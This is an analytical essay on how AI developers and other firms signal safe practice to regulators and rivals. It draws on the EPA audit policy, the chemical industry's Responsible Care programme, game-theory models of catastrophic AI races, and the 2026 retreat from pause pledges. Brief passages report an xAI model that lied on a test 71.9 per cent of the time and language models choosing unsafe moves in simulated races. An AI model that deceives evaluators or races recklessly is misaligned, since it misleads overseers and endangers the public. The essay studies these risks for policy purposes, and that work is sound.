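The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an Audit Policy in 1995 with conditions meant to limit such abuse. To escape the entire punitive part of a penalty, a firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and before the agency announces an inspection. It must normally correct the violation within 60 days. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and recent repeat violations, and the firm must still pay back whatever it saved by violating.

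About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations in 2005, while the agency inspected or evaluated 21,000 and regulated about 1.1 million. The agency had penalty data for 70 per cent of the disclosures made from 2001 to 2005, and 97 per cent of those led to a complete waiver. But Stafford's earlier study of hazardous waste found no significant evidence that the federal policy had changed overall compliance. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that most disclosures in the early years concerned reporting and record-keeping. A regulator may therefore learn little about a firm's serious risks from a long list of minor disclosures.

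Penalty discounts can also do harm where enforcement is weak. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that lower penalties for firms that report themselves or run compliance programmes can make misconduct more profitable and increase the damage to society. They also argue that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at the firm or the managers themselves.

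### Responsible Care

Firms sometimes promise better conduct partly to avoid regulation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the American chemical industry, created the Responsible Care programme. Public opinion of the industry had worsened after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total.

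The codes specified the kinds of programme firms should run, but firms chose their own targets. Firms assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, with no outside check. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme but had not expelled any.

King and Lenox studied what followed in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

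Firms with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2.

These figures show that membership was a poor signal, since a regulator who took it as evidence of cleaner production would on average have been wrong. They do not prove that joining made firms worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, and the programme may have helped in ways the emissions data do not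 capture.

A careless firm could join by paying its dues, filling in a self-assessment and setting itself easy targets. It also had more to gain than a clean firm, because membership offered some protection from blame after an accident. This reverses the separation condition, which requires the signal to cost the careless firm more.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants. The institute twice showed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can investigate firms and impose sanctions.

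The chemical industry later moved in that direction. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered the research, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

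### When users rely on the regulator's record

Users who cannot judge an AI developer may find it easier to judge its regulator. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) models this with a user, a developer and a regulator. The developer gains 4 if the user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it 0.5. A strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator also gains 4 from adoption, for example through taxes on sales, but being strict costs it 0.5 in one version of the model and 5 in another.

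If users always adopt, a regulator facing a safe developer earns 4 by being lenient and 3.5 by being strict, so it chooses to be lenient. A reward for catching unsafe developers encourages strictness only while some developers are unsafe.

Suppose users adopt only when the regulator has a record of strictness. With the lower cost, a strict regulator facing a safe developer earns 3.5 and a lenient one earns nothing. The developer then earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe. Users' trust gives the regulator a reason to be strict, which gives the developer a reason to be safe. But if strictness costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by being strict even when everyone else behaves well, so the arrangement fails.

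Buscemi and colleagues also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all three roles. In single-round games, conditional trust promoted adoption, strict regulation and safe development with GPT-4o but produced little trust with Mistral Large. They conclude from all their experiments that conditional trust can encourage developers and regulators to defect. The choices of two language models are weak evidence about how real agencies would behave, especially when the models disagree.

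The payoffs also apply only if users know the regulator's record. Balabanova and colleagues let commentators supply that information by investigating regulators instead of developers. This protects users less directly, because a user who learns only that the regulator is strict may still adopt an unsafe product, and the developer pays a fine after the harm is done.

### What a careless developer would pay to look careful

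AI developers can offer a regulator signals of safe practice such as incident reports, voluntary commitments and audits. A regulator learns more from a signal when a careless developer would have to spend, or give up, more to offer the same one.

A prompt report of an incident that outsiders would probably never have discovered is informative, because the developer gives up a good chance of avoiding any penalty. A careless developer could make one such report and lose fairly little. It would lose more by always reporting, because it has more incidents to report and would soon become ineligible for any penalty discount that excludes repeat offenders.

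A developer's report of its own incident loses most of its value as a signal if it is delayed. For example, a developer that would face a penalty of 100 if others revealed the incident, and 20 if it reported first, gains by reporting once the chance of exposure exceeds 20 per cent. When a journalist or a victim is about to speak, even the most careless developer would report, so the regulator learns little from a report made then that it would not have heard anyway. The length of the delay may then be more informative than the report, provided the regulator can establish when the developer first knew. The EPA's 21-day limit takes this delay into account.

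A voluntary agreement to adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors resembles Responsible Care if nobody can enforce it. A careless developer can join by paying for paperwork and an auditor it chooses, then withdraw when the commitment becomes expensive. It is harder for a careless developer to pass as a safe one if the auditors must send their findings to a regulator that can act on them.

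When the law requires every developer to have an audit, only the findings can signal which developers are careful. If auditors read only documents, a careless developer can pass by producing good ones. If they examine actual practice without warning, and a bad finding harms the developer enough, it has to take care whenever they might come.

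## Signals of safe practice to rivals

Clients who believe that a developer takes care will use its products, and regulators who believe this will inspect it less often. For a rival, the choice is harder. It may take care too, because it no longer fears losing ground, or it may get ahead while the developer is slowed by its precautions. The signal can therefore make the industry safer or cause the developer to lose its place in the market.

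The chemical firms had a similar problem, and a small chance that a neighbour was playing tit-for-tat kept them careful until near the end. But their game ended on a fixed date and had no winner. A race to build a powerful AI system ends sooner if the developers hurry, and the first to finish may take most of the gain.

### A race that speed shortens

Suppose two developers, East and West, each have twenty steps to complete. In each period they simultaneously choose care, which moves a developer one step, or speed, which moves it two. They also receive the same gains as the chemical firms in each period: 4 each if both take care, nothing if both choose speed, and 5 for a developer that speeds alone while its careful rival loses 1. The first to finish wins a prize W. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and they split the prize if they are exactly tied.

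A developer with a lead can keep it by choosing speed from then on, because its rival can go no faster. The first to speed alone can therefore be sure of the prize. Suppose each developer expects the other to take care in the first period. By speeding, either of them could collect at least 5 + W. If both took care to the end, each would get 80 + W/2, and no other course of play gives the two of them more in total. At least one developer will therefore speed at once if

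5 + W > 80 + W/2,

which means a prize above 150.

A reputation for tit-for-tat barely raises this limit. If each developer sees a 5 per cent chance that the other plays tit-for-tat, the limit becomes 158. Retaliation deprives the developer that lapsed of later gains from mutual care, but it does not remove the lead that developer gained. Each extra step in the race raises the limit by only about 8, so with a prize of 1,500, the developers cannot both be certain to take care at the start unless the race has almost 190 steps.

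Speed also cuts the race from twenty periods to ten, which matters if the developers are impatient. Suppose they weight each period's payoffs at 95 per cent of the previous period's. The limit would be about 245 if the prize always came in period 20, but it is only about 105 because speed brings the prize forward to period 10. A developer with two steps to go can also finish in one move, before its rival can respond.

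This model of the race omits the risk of a disaster that would ruin both developers. That risk gives each developer its own reason to slow down, but formal models differ on how strong that reason is.

### Shared danger and a private prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses its safety level once, from 0 to 1. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful project is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

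If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. With μ = 2 and e = 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
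| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader far enough ahead therefore chooses full safety, and it chooses less as its rival gets closer. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figures from 33 to 19 per cent and from 42 to 23 per cent.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. With e = 0.5, μ = 5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety here, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. Polborn (2025) also modelled a dangerous contest in which adding players reduces recklessness.

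*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to cause disaster when it arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

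Dziuda explained this last result in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. A disaster harms a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose a win is worth 100, every firm loses 300 in a disaster, and three firms are already racing with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A fourth firm that stays out expects to lose 120. If it joins without changing the chance of disaster, and has a one-in-four chance of winning when no disaster happens, it expects to lose 105.

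In the Chicago model, signals between rivals have some value. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This depends on commitment because a rival that expects the firm to speed up again later has little reason to slow down now.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one firm acting alone. In Gan's model, three labs race from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Racing takes them 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they use for capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry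 gets only part of the benefit.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent starting risk from another group's scenario and calls the results illustrative. They are more useful for showing what drives the race than as estimates. Competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two methods of calculation. This share falls to 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent. Most of the remainder arises because each lab counts only its own share of the harm it may cause.

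### When a rival answers restraint with restraint

A model can show whether a rival would return a favour only if the players can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

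If the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium. In between, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

In one example from the middle range, a firm slightly ahead slows to a safe pace. If its rival races whatever happens, slowing earns the leader 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would get by continuing to race. If the rival stops racing when it draws level, slowing leads both firms to stay safe permanently, which both prefer. In either case the rival races at full speed until it catches up, so the leader cannot tell from the rival's first response whether it is exploiting the slowdown or about to cooperate.

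In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger hazard favours restraint because a leader that slows down reduces the danger to itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that the size of the catastrophe deters nobody, because the shared loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy. That is plausible if a player would face the same danger whoever went first. Repeated play can even make competition worse, according to *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on a race between the United States and China.

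Restraint also depends on how soon each firm would notice a rival's lapse. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys the system, after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing in secret builds up a lead during the lag, so restraint in the middle range survives only if the lag is short enough. With the payoffs above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. Reducing the hazard by a third, to 0.6, lowers the maximum to about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long.

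*Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds a committed type of firm that never stops racing, and a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm earns less by stopping than by racing against the committed type, so it is less willing to stop if it suspects its rival is of that type. In the 1982 models, by contrast, a small chance of an unusual type supported cooperation.

### People and language models in a race

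Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people from an earlier experiment in an idealised development race (*Humans Are More Diverse*). In each round, two players choose between Safe, which advances them by 1, and Unsafe, which advances them by 1.5 and has a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are level.

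Unsafe play puts only the winner at risk of losing everything. That risk is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Even when the maximum is 90 per cent, the temptation to choose Unsafe is strong. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would face a 10 per cent risk of losing everything but an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. A rival who notices the Unsafe choice can draw level by choosing Unsafe once, but only if the race lasts long enough.

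Average play over the first five rounds varied widely.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but similar averages can come from different patterns of play. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people appeared in all of them, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but for GPT-5-nano the gap in progress mattered most. A signal of care can influence a player who responds to its rival's moves, but it will have much less effect on one who responds only to the gap in progress.

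The models played against copies of themselves, so a cautious model faced a cautious opponent. This makes its restraint look easier to sustain than it would be against a different opponent.

Pham and colleagues also warn that sensible-looking moves do not show that a model understood the game. They gave 685 questions to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Replacing the words for safe and unsafe with letters could also change its play, depending on which letter stood for which word. They did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison with people, so those models may have understood the race much better, or may have responded mainly to the word "Unsafe".

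Nobody knew which round would be the last, so the experiment is better evidence of how players respond to a rival than of whether reputation fades as a known end approaches.

### What a rival can check, and what it costs to show

A rival can see what a developer releases and publishes, but it cannot easily see how capable the unreleased systems are, how fast they are improving, or whether staff follow the published safety rules in daily work. The policy researcher Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers will cut more corners as long as they cannot show each other that they are taking precautions.

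Under Brundage's test for benign developers, outsiders should have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one or let thieves take its technology. They should also be able to trust that what it publishes about risks and uses is complete and accurate. If it began to plan something harmful, there should be visible signs early enough for others to act. This early warning matters most to a rival because it leaves less time for a secret lead to grow.

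Proving safe practice to rivals could expose trade secrets or weaken security. Brundage suggests neutral auditors who confirm a claim without passing on the evidence, and legal disclosure rules so that no company has to go first. Companies could also share information in stages, each responding to the other's last disclosure. Rewards for whistleblowers would help to expose hidden data centres and companies that show auditors the wrong model. Arms control has precedents, such as a joint experiment by American and Soviet scientists to test whether each country could detect the other's underground nuclear tests.

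Even perfect proof of safe practice could backfire by showing how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, making capabilities public raised the risk of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find that this result depends on the assumption that a tiny advantage guarantees a win. When luck also matters, developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the danger from those who learn that they are close.

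Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency because firms in their model can respond to what they see, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and so cannot reward each other for restraint. In Gan's extreme case, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

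A developer might instead prove how fast it is moving without showing how far it has got. For example, an auditor could confirm what share of the developer's computing power goes into capability research. But a rival would need to see a large cut in that share before it could safely slow down much. In Gan's calibration, a cut from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish only from 18 to about 22 months, because total computing power keeps growing.

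### Pledges that depend on rivals

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached certain levels of capability, the company would have matching safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

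Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created heavy pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting they had them could require a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

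Gallagher sees the rewrite as the predictable result of letting companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. She quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who warned in 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. But she partly agrees with Kaplan. She thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and she wants standards that bind every developer.

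A rival learns little about a developer's type from a promise to pause only with a significant lead, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with no special commitment to safety also takes more care as its lead grows. If every developer made the same promise, at most one would have to pause at any time, since only one can have a significant lead over all the others. None would have to pause in a close race, when the danger in the model is highest.

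The condition also differs from tit-for-tat because it depends on a rival's position rather than its conduct. A careful competitor that is close behind gets no pause in return. The old promise had the opposite weakness, since a rival could expect Anthropic to pause no matter how recklessly the rival behaved.

Other developers have also given rivals reasons for doubt. Gallagher reports that xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on one test, then a week later released one that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company replied that the rule did not cover a coding model. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the AI Safety Index's reviewers thought the retreat from promises to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

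In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported that Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other companies to do so, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

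This is close to the exchange of disclosures that Brundage proposed. But it is not yet clear whether either company has let an evaluator in, and a careless developer can make the same promises as easily as a careful one. The value of these promises to a rival depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can see unreleased systems and whether they can report a problem without the company's permission. An evaluator with those powers could help a rival learn of a lapse much sooner.

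Later that month, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Its audits may make each project safer, but a lab in his model still gains as much as before by going faster.

### An end phase or closer competition?

Developers may have weakened their promises because they see the end of the race approaching and have less future trust to protect, or because rivals have caught up, even though they value their reputations as much as before. These explanations are hard to separate because a rival that speeds up also brings the end of the race nearer.

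Some events would change either how close the developers are to the finish or their relative positions, but not both. A new technique that every developer learns at once brings the finish closer but leaves their positions unchanged, so if promises weakened afterward, that would point to an end phase. A chip shortage at one company changes the positions but leaves its rivals about as far from the finish as before. If those rivals then restored their promises, competition would be the better explanation.

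Looking at which precautions developers drop would also help. Closer competition gives them a reason to drop precautions that take time, such as long tests before a release, but much less reason to drop incident reports or protection for whistleblowers, which hardly slow research. A developer in an end phase would drop those as well, once the trust they earned no longer justified keeping them.

The companies' statements are weak evidence, because a developer in an end phase would also prefer to blame its rivals. Karnofsky's account suggests another explanation, that the old rule was distorting the company's judgment of its own models and needed replacing regardless of what rivals did. A company could also weaken its promise without making its practice less safe.

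Closer competition explains the record so far somewhat better than a declining concern for reputation does. Anthropic tied its pause explicitly to its lead, and both it and OpenAI have since promised outsiders more access. A company that no longer valued its reputation would have little reason to make that promise unless it expected to lose nothing by it. A stronger test will come if a developer with a clear lead builds a model that is too dangerous to continue with under its own policy, because competition would then no longer excuse it from pausing.
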